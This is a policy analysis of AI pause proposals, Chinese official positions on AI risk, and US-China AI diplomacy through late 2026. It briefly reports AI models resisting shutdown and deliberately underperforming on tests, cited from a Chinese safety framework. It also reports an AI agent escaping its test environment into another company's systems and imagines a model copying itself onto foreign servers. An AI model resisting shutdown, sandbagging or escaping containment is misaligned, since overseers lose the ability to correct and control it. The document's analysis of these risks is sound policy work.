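# Engaging China on AI Risk: Diplomacy, Advocacy and Chinese Support for a Pause

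## What a pause on AI would mean and why China matters to it

A pause on AI would halt the development of AI systems above some level of capability, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Most AI would be unaffected, because a pause targets frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and, beyond that, superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). Advocates of a pause most fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. They want time to learn how to prevent this, and they doubt that companies and countries in a race will take that time unprompted.

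China matters to a pause because Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that the best US model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, on the measure in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Many Chinese labs also publish their models for anyone to download, and no later agreement could recall those copies. A pause that bound only American companies would therefore leave Chinese developers working near the frontier. An AI system that nobody can control would endanger people everywhere, regardless of where it was built.

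### What the advocates have asked for

The best-known demand is still *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, signed by more than 31,000 people, called on all AI labs to stop immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that same month. The halt was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter named no country. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the halt would apply only to the largest training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Products already on sale and other AI research could continue.

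The institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The prohibition would stay in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". About 65,000 people, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed within weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The count has since passed 134,000.

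These are different requests. The 2023 letter would have stopped work that labs were doing that spring, at a threshold everyone could roughly identify. The 2025 statement would prohibit something nobody had yet built, and it has no computing threshold, end date or enforcer. Its definition also varies slightly between sources. The preamble, as the blogger thezvi reproduced it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that beats all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's announcement has "most cognitive tasks". One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said there: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. So a person could sign the 2025 statement and still oppose stopping any training run under way today. The statement also doesn't specify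 whose public has to buy in, or how anyone would measure that in a country without competitive elections.

PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group, has gone further into the machinery. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for all UN member states to sign. It would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve new training runs above a certain size, and would approve each deployment too. Developers could train the most powerful general systems only if they could guarantee safety. A system would count as one of these if it met any of the following tests:

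- more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that training takes
- expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's

To catch cheats, the agency would track specialised chips, inspect data centres and chip factories, monitor energy use and encourage whistleblowers.

In the next version, PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Frontier models passed that score long ago, so the treaty as drafted would stop companies from training even another model like those they now sell. PauseAI also called American and Chinese involvement "crucial" and asked for a treaty-making process that no single country could veto. PauseAI (2026) added a different kind of veto, which would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment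 of a superhuman system even if it was safe, for instance because they objected to the values its makers had given it. With enough partners, China could use that clause to block an American system, or the United States could use it to block a Chinese one.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

The usual objection to a pause is that China would not join it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

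Someone who raises China as an objection to a pause may have one of several worries in mind. China might refuse to sign an agreement, or it might sign one and then train AI models in secret. Or the person may be picturing the US halting without any agreement, which would give China the lead.

Most advocates of a pause say they want an international agreement, not an American halt without one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue on a widely read blog, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause while the opponent responds as if it were unilateral. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a halt, who wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that no country would fall behind by doing so. It also quotes David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the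 United States and China, then everyone else. PauseAI mainly wants an international pause under a treaty, according to its *FAQ*, and China would have to sign that treaty.

PauseAI would welcome an early American pause, but its main goal is an international treaty. It opens both the 2024 and the 2025 versions of its proposal by saying that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and it singles out the United States. It then concedes that no country will hold back for long if its rivals do not, "which is why" it wants a global pause. In *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI accepts that if one country stops alone, a less cooperative one may build the first human-level AI.

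The supporter of a pause in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue grants that it is not obvious China would sign an agreement, but thinks somebody should offer one. He argues that China is behind in AI and so has more to gain from a pause, that President Xi Jinping has voiced some concern about AI risk, and that a framework drafted now would be ready if an alarming accident changed the minds of both governments. PauseAI adds that a government so attached to control has more reason than most to fear a technology it cannot control. To guard against cheating, the supporter proposes that each side monitor the other's data centres.

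The Future of Life Institute answered differently in 2023, arguing that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up. That argument depended on the size of the American lead, and a lead of 2.7% gives it little support.

### From talking to prohibition

If the advocates' answer is an agreement with China, its effect depends on what it requires, because governments can cooperate on AI without stopping any AI development. The measures below run from weakest to strongest.

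| Measure | What a government would have to do | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Send officials to meet the other side | None |
| Incident channel | Staff a contact point and warn the other side of serious AI-related incidents | None |
| Shared testing standards | Agree on what to test for and how, and make developers run the tests before release | May delay a release |
| Red lines (agreed limits on what AI may do) | Forbid the listed behaviour or uses, watch for breaches and act on them | Stops whatever crosses a line; capability can keep growing |
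| Conditional pause | Accept in advance that an agreed finding of danger triggers a halt, then impose it on its own companies | None until the trigger, then a halt |
| Prohibition | Outlaw development above a set line and let others verify compliance | A halt from the start, until the conditions for lifting it are met |

The two governments are near the top of this table, at the weak end. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices is weaker than sharing a standard because neither side has to change its tests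 or accept the other's results. Both governments do have practices to compare. Chinese models must clear safety and content reviews before release, Hajdari notes, and the Center for American Progress describes a secretive American scheme that amounts to licensing.

The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the new US-China "dialogue on superintelligence" is a dialogue on AI. The name is not evidence that the two governments are discussing the prohibition in the 2025 statement.

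"Pacing" is also an ambiguous term. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 letter urging Washington to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Center for American Progress points out that the letter left the mechanisms undefined, so pacing could mean tougher testing, a conditional pause, or something in between. The think tank's own suggestions for the US-China talks are modest: an "AI red phone", a working group, and a shared definition of the "genuine security threat" that would call for slowing down later. Agreeing on that definition would be a step towards a red line or a trigger, but it would not yet oblige anyone to stop.

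A conditional pause needs such a trigger. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a treaty under which signatories would pause once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judged the risks, including loss of control, unacceptable. Deciding who makes that judgement is the hard part. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in questions reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), asked what happens if the parties disagree about whether the agreed conditions have been met. He also asked whether a US-China deal would require capital controls, to keep American investors from funding chip factories and AI labs in third countries, and whether Washington would have to revoke researchers' passports. These are fair questions, because a government that joined a pause would take on duties well beyond telling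 a few companies to stop.

The fullest draft of a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) would cap the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP, track AI chips and check what their owners use them for, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. In MIRI's *Summary*, a technical body would do the checking under an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would approve inspections and act by unanimous consensus, so each of the two countries would hold a veto.

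Scher and colleagues believe their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though progress in AI could weaken it. They say the political will does not exist. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that it is hard for inspectors to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

### Official and unofficial talks

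Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, such as the Washington summit that produced the incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Only Track 1 talks can commit a state to anything in the table above.

Track 2 means unofficial talks between scholars, scientists or former officials. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings held since 2023 at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. Participants can propose ideas that no diplomat could, because their signatures bind nobody else.

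Meetings that serving officials also attend are usually called Track 1.5. The Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, began as a meeting of scholars and became Track 1.5 in 2014, when its Chinese hosts opened it to serving defence officials. Officials at such meetings can listen and take messages back to their governments, but their attendance does not amount to negotiation.

### Who decides in Beijing

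Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, set the direction of Chinese AI policy along with Party commissions on cyberspace and on science and technology. Ministries turn that direction into rules and budgets. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry, the Ministry of Science and Technology has a role in research and ethics, and the Foreign Ministry has a large role in talks abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China, an internet regulator that answers to both the Party and the state, oversees the review of public chatbots and similar services. Academics also advise at several levels. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Such advisers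 can bring ideas to the leadership, and a ministry can tighten a testing rule within its own field, but a pause would affect industry, the military and the rivalry with the United States all at once, so agreeing to one would probably require Xi's own decision.

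## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about AI risk

As far as the public record shows, neither Xi Jinping nor any other Chinese official has endorsed a pause on AI or explicitly rejected one. Since 2023, official texts on AI risk have moved from general remarks about ethics to specific concerns about AI that deceives people or improves itself. The response officials propose has changed much less. They still want to regulate the industry better while it keeps growing.

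These texts are hard to interpret in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. An official who promises *anquan* AI may mean AI that people can control, AI that hackers can't break into, or a chatbot that avoids politically sensitive topics. Senior Party leaders had for years promised AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks they mostly had national security in mind. A clearer phrase, that AI should be "always under human control", appeared in September 2021 in non-binding ethical norms from an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, and Xi has since adopted it.

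### From the "stop button" to the "gray rhino"

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that he wanted to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and to ensure that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). A stop button is less than a pause, because it switches off a system that has gone wrong, and a company can install one and keep training bigger models.

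Zhang came closer to calling for restraint when he said that leading companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Taken literally, that is a red line on development, though he did not specify a threshold or an enforcer. He also asked for warning mechanisms and for testing throughout an AI system's life. He accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of "hegemony", a complaint that recurs in milder forms in later Chinese texts.

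China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi launched that October, contains the human-control phrase, proposes testing AI according to its level of risk, and supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It also says all countries, whatever their size or political system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and it opposes barriers in the AI supply chain. A pause that bound every country equally might be compatible with this principle, but MIRI's draft agreement would be harder to reconcile with it because its executive council starts with only two members.

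Unlike those two texts, which addressed the world, the resolution of the Party's third plenum in July 2024 was addressed to its own officials. The third plenum is a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. The resolution, the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), has one clause on AI risk, a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause is in the national security section, in the same paragraph as disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Sheehan infers from this placement that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public and not chatbot content, which the resolution covers elsewhere.

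Later commentary made it less clear which risks the clause covered. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for work on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". China Media Project (2024) agreed that AI safety had moved quickly up the Party's agenda but noted that the resolution contained few specifics. The clause commits China to domestic regulation of some kind but not to any action abroad, and the oversight it calls for could mean anything from paperwork to a licence for each training run.

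Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to the official summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), published by the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, he warned that "disorderly competition" between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted "strong and effective rules" made through the UN, drawing on its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity. Nuclear safety rules let countries keep building reactors, so that example suggests regulation more than prohibition.

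Ding also compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver won't dare to accelerate without knowing that the brakes work. The comparison supports safety measures, but as a way to make fast development possible. He said China was developing AI "mainly" to transform its economy and improve people's lives, and would not engage in "excessive international competition". Someone hoping for a pause could take encouragement from that last remark, though it is far from an offer to stop developing AI.

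Three months later Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he called for self-reliance, a nationwide mobilisation of resources, a focus on applications, and development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that the session's language on preventing risk resembled a document from CnAISDA, the network China presents as its AI safety institute. The document's aims included setting early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". A conditional pause would need such thresholds, but it would also need an obligation to stop once a system crosses one, which is missing here. The thresholds were also proposed by CnAISDA, not the Politburo.

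The balance between growth and safety is clearest in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released that July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. Others call for "bold experimentation", faster construction of data centres and wider use of AI in everything from farming to health care. The safety point covers risk assessment, testing, and sharing information about threats and emergencies, which is roughly what an incident channel is for. Under international cooperation, the plan also proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". If that means countries accepting each other's test results, it goes further than the exchange of best practices that Bessent expected from the US-China talks.

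### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi (2026) put development first in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote at the next WAIC on 17 July 2026. He called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and a "rare, historic opportunity", and wanted governments to encourage open source and help every industry use the technology. He said China's core AI industries were already worth at least a trillion yuan.

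Xi's second point was about risk. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "always under human control". In the same paragraph he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase presumably aimed at American export controls. The rest of the speech covered cultural diversity, the role of the UN and help for developing countries, including 5,000 training places over five years.

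Near the end of the speech, Xi said that with AI advancing at "a staggering speed" governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Western readers have quoted this sentence more hopefully than any other. In the Chinese version, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. The official English loses this "the faster, the more" link. Xi took the speed as given and asked governments to keep up with it. He did not mention slowing the technology down to give them more time.

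Xi also left "loss of control" undefined. He may have meant AI that nobody can stop, or something looser, such as misuse spreading faster than regulators can respond. He asked other governments to set up warning and emergency systems and to coordinate their rules and technical standards, which are relatively weak measures. Where Zhang had worried about a wild horse bolting, Xi's image for Chinese policy was a "fine steed" that gallops "with both speed and stability".

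### Willingness to coordinate, or public relations?

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of these statements, along with others by Chinese scientists, and treats them as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Its opening claim, that China has consistently signalled a willingness to "engage on global AI governance", seems right, but it is modest, because a government can engage on governance just by attending meetings. The memo doesn't claim that Beijing supports a pause, and the only pause it mentions is the one called for in the 2023 open letter, which one of the scientists signed.

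The memo argues for one side, though, and its excerpts make China sound more worried and less ambitious than the full texts do. It quotes Xi on human control but leaves out his next sentence, which objects to overstretching national security, and everything he said about growth. It includes the Initiative's support for a UN institution but omits the equal right to develop AI. For Ding, it relies on a video of the event, where the English is "reckless competition", while the official summary has the milder "disorderly". The July 2026 version of the memo also described Xi as warning "that AI could escape human control". MIRI was right to remove that description in October, because Xi had called for precautions without saying what he thought might happen.

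Lao Mein, a pseudonymous forum writer in China, took the opposite view. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023) responded to foreigners who saw an early Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty. Lao Mein called the guideline "a PR statement" and wrote that "No one in China is talking about it." Even if it became law, Lao Mein argued, it would only regulate AI at home, probably because Beijing saw the technology as a threat to stability. Lao Mein added that a country's regulation of nuclear power tells you little about whether it will give up nuclear weapons, and that China "wants to win".

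Lao Mein wrote in spring 2023, before Zhang's speech and the texts that followed it, and offered almost no evidence, as one commenter complained. If talk of AI risk were only public relations for foreigners, it should also be rare in texts the Party writes for its own officials, but it appears in the plenum resolution, the *People's Daily* op-ed and the Politburo session.

The nuclear analogy has held up better. The same commenter replied that domestic regulation is at least some sign of interest in a treaty. That seems fair, since a state that already inspects its own companies has some of the institutions a treaty would need, though it may not want to use them for that purpose. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risk from the UK's 2023 summit, is a similar case. Sheehan notes that signing created no new obligations, and that Chinese officials had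 another reason to attend, since they feared being shut out while others wrote the rules. His position lies between MIRI's and Lao Mein's. He thinks concern about AI safety is growing in China, that the fear of falling further behind the United States is at least as strong, and that binding agreements on frontier AI are "a long shot".

### What China has done

China's actions should count for more than its leaders' speeches, and it has regulated AI companies for longer than most countries. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes binding rules that cover both recommendation algorithms and chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the first of these rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required companies to carry out safety or security evaluations, which were meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect users' rights and had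 little to do with AI escaping control. So Beijing is willing to impose requirements on its AI companies before they release a product, though it has done so mainly to control what the products say.

Chinese guidance covers loss of control far more than these rules do. In September 2025 the Chinese standards body TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers it a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, including both risks from recent advances and the Party's usual concern with content. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026 and is blunter. In the passages that MIRI quotes, TC260 described a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, and said that the possibility of this outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance". It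 also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models, and covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming on tests.

The framework is the strongest evidence that some people in China take AI risk seriously, because standards officials have little reason to write technical guidance as propaganda. But it contains recommendations, and a company that ignored them would not automatically be breaking the law.

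Much of the Chinese government's effort goes into spreading AI through factories, services and public administration, under a programme called AI Plus. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* calls this a "grand AI experiment". Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel that China's advantage "was never about building the largest model" (Asia Times, 2026). This approach might be compatible with a pause, because a factory can install today's models without anyone training a more dangerous one. But AI Plus doesn't show how much Beijing wants the most powerful models.

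At the 2026 conference, Xi announced the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", meant to "promote vigorously AI development and governance", and announced training places, application centres and a weather-warning system alongside it. One attendee told Fortune (2026) that the speech signalled to developing countries that China could be a reliable partner and would not let America monopolise AI. WAICO was a chance for Beijing to propose an agency that could restrain AI development, but none of these plans involves inspecting data centres or limiting training runs.

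In May 2024 the AI developer Zhipu AI became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge made at a summit in Seoul to put safeguards on large models. The pledge is better evidence of Zhipu's judgement than of the Chinese government's, and a company can keep it while still training a more capable model every year. Sheehan also found that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research, unlike their American counterparts.

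### Asked about a pause

In September 2026, Chinese officials had to respond to calls for an AI slowdown. On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

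Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun addressed the subject on the Monday, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). This is the closest any official has come to rejecting a slowdown. But it is hard to tell how much of his statement was about the slowdown, because Amodei had attached it to measures meant to hold China back. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) treated the statement as a response to those measures. Guo is also very unlikely to have been dismissing the risk of loss of control, since TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI on the same day.

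Guo was milder a day later, when a reporter asked about the American calls to slow down and how China assessed the risks. He replied that AI's "incredible speed" made it more important to strengthen safeguards against its "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He cited the new framework as an example of China's work on the problem and added that no country or company could solve it alone.

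The most direct question came on 8 December, when a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated pause. This time the question did not mention chip controls. Amodei had by then said that he opposed a pause by American companies alone but would want action if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause" that included China, a condition also reported in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). According to the Chinese account in Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the ministry had noted Amodei's remarks, that AI should develop for the good of humanity, and that governments should calibrate regulation precisely and promptly improve their measures against loss of control.

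That is almost word for word what Xi said in July, and Guo had repeated it in September. Mao neither endorsed nor rejected a pause. If the leadership had decided against one, she could easily have called the idea unrealistic or unfair to developing countries, so her answer left the possibility open. But repeating a five-month-old formula also suggests that nobody had given her a new position to announce. She said China wanted to discuss AI safety at the UN and in other multilateral forums, although Beijing had by then also agreed to discuss AI with Washington directly.

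## What the US and Chinese governments have discussed since 2023

As far as the public record shows, a pause has never been on the agenda of an official US-China meeting. Three years of on-and-off talks have produced a short statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue to "exchange views", and an agreement to set up an incident channel. Officials may have raised a pause in private. But President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI, and Bessent, who leads the talks for him, ruled out a pause twelve days before he met the Chinese delegation.

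### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). So the idea is older than the Trump administration's proposal for an incident channel, and Chinese leaders apparently liked it from the start.

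The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. Both governments called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily, a state newspaper, but their summaries otherwise had little in common. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against US restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI governance.

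Four people who attended gave a gloomier account two years later, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough*. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic. The timing was also poor, because the US election was months away and Beijing could not know whether the next president would keep any promise. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

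That account may be one-sided, since the hopes it describes are American. It also doesn't fit well with the Party's third plenum, held two months after Geneva, which listed AI safety alongside biosecurity and disaster relief. Opinion in Beijing may have been shifting quickly, or the Chinese diplomats in Geneva may not have been the people in China who worried about AI.

The one substantive agreement of the Biden years came in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks with the United States that July in protest at arms sales to Taiwan, so any joint statement on nuclear weapons was an achievement. But it required nothing new of the United States, which had already made the same commitment, as had Britain and France.

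The Lima agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though people sometimes describe it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. AI could still help to interpret radar data or draw up options for a commander. Neither government can check whether the other is complying. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic". It wants the two countries to weigh the possible benefits and risks, then identify red lines that both can accept.

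The agreement shows that Washington and Beijing can settle on a red line for AI, but neither wanted to cross this one. A pause would require both to give up something they are spending heavily to get.

### Starting again under Trump

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted saw "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

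They had reason to be cautious. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed recent American moves against China, including a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science. Kratsios alleged that groups in China were stealing the most advanced American AI on an "industrial" scale. By July, Asia Times expected intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models to be near the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. Stopping Chinese companies from copying American models is a commercial and strategic aim, and an agreement on it might do nothing about loss of control.

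The first session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the American proposal, under which each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty.

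Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Americans had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask labs in both countries to share information about threats, according to an earlier Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. It isn't clear how much of this they covered. Li called the talks "not bad". The two sides agreed to meet again on AI without setting a date, place or format.

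Bessent told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The Chinese summary referred only to issues "relating to AI". Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only in the new format, since the Geneva meeting had also been an official dialogue on AI.

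Who runs the talks may matter more than what they are called. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, whereas trade negotiators ran these, in between discussions of tariffs and rare earths. This probably helped get AI on to the agenda, because the trade teams meet regularly and have the leaders' attention. It also means that the next trade dispute could stop the AI talks. The tariff truce runs for only months at a time, and the leaders extended it by just two months in September.

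### The Washington summit

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. Its three sentences on AI cover only the dialogue and the incident channel. By then Beijing had announced an agreement to launch the dialogue (in May), its first session (24 September) and its establishment (26 September).

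The American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is almost identical on these points apart from the name of the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake". The only primary source for this agreement is American. The Chinese list does not mention it and uses "AI" throughout, and Xi was still saying "AI" in Shenzhen two months later, at least in the official English.

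The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wu reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the small steps were worthwhile. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw them as an attempt to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". That is a fair defence of modest agreements, because working-level contacts can outlast a friendship between two presidents.

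### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed this out on the day of the announcement and noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's original proposal set a rough threshold by covering only national security events, but the published texts dropped that limit and refer simply to "incidents".

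In a recent case, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tsinghua CISS cites this as a reason why sustained communication between the two countries has become more vital. Whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident depends on the definition. If the definition requires harm to national security, it probably would not, because one company's agent had got into another company's systems. If the definition is based on loss of control, an agent that leaves its test environment is a very good example of what the channel is for.

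A week after Bessent's November speech, public statements still did not identify who would run the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains why staffing the channel takes more than naming a contact. In the US, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department, the Treasury and the State Department could all contribute, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for talking with China about reducing risk. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified evaluation process for cyber risks, which Asia Society describes as voluntary, contested and incomplete. China has a similar problem, with its internet regulator, industry ministry, Foreign Ministry, security services and military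 all involved.

A warning might reach an official who cannot judge it. Suppose a Chinese lab reported that one of its models had copied itself on to servers abroad. The official who received the message in Washington would need technical staff who could ask the right questions, and permission to alert American companies. Chinese officials would want to know whether the United States might use the admission to justify sanctions. If that risk looked serious, a Chinese official would be safest saying nothing, and an American official would face much the same temptation if the model came from an American lab.

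The public statements don't cover what should happen after an alert either. Neither side has promised to investigate, answer questions or stop a system that has gone wrong. There is also no sign that the two governments have discussed using an alert to trigger a conditional pause.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* offers provisional recommendations for filling some of these gaps. The channel would carry only technical information about shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. Incidents that one government blames on the other would be handled through other channels. Participation would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. The two sides would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working.

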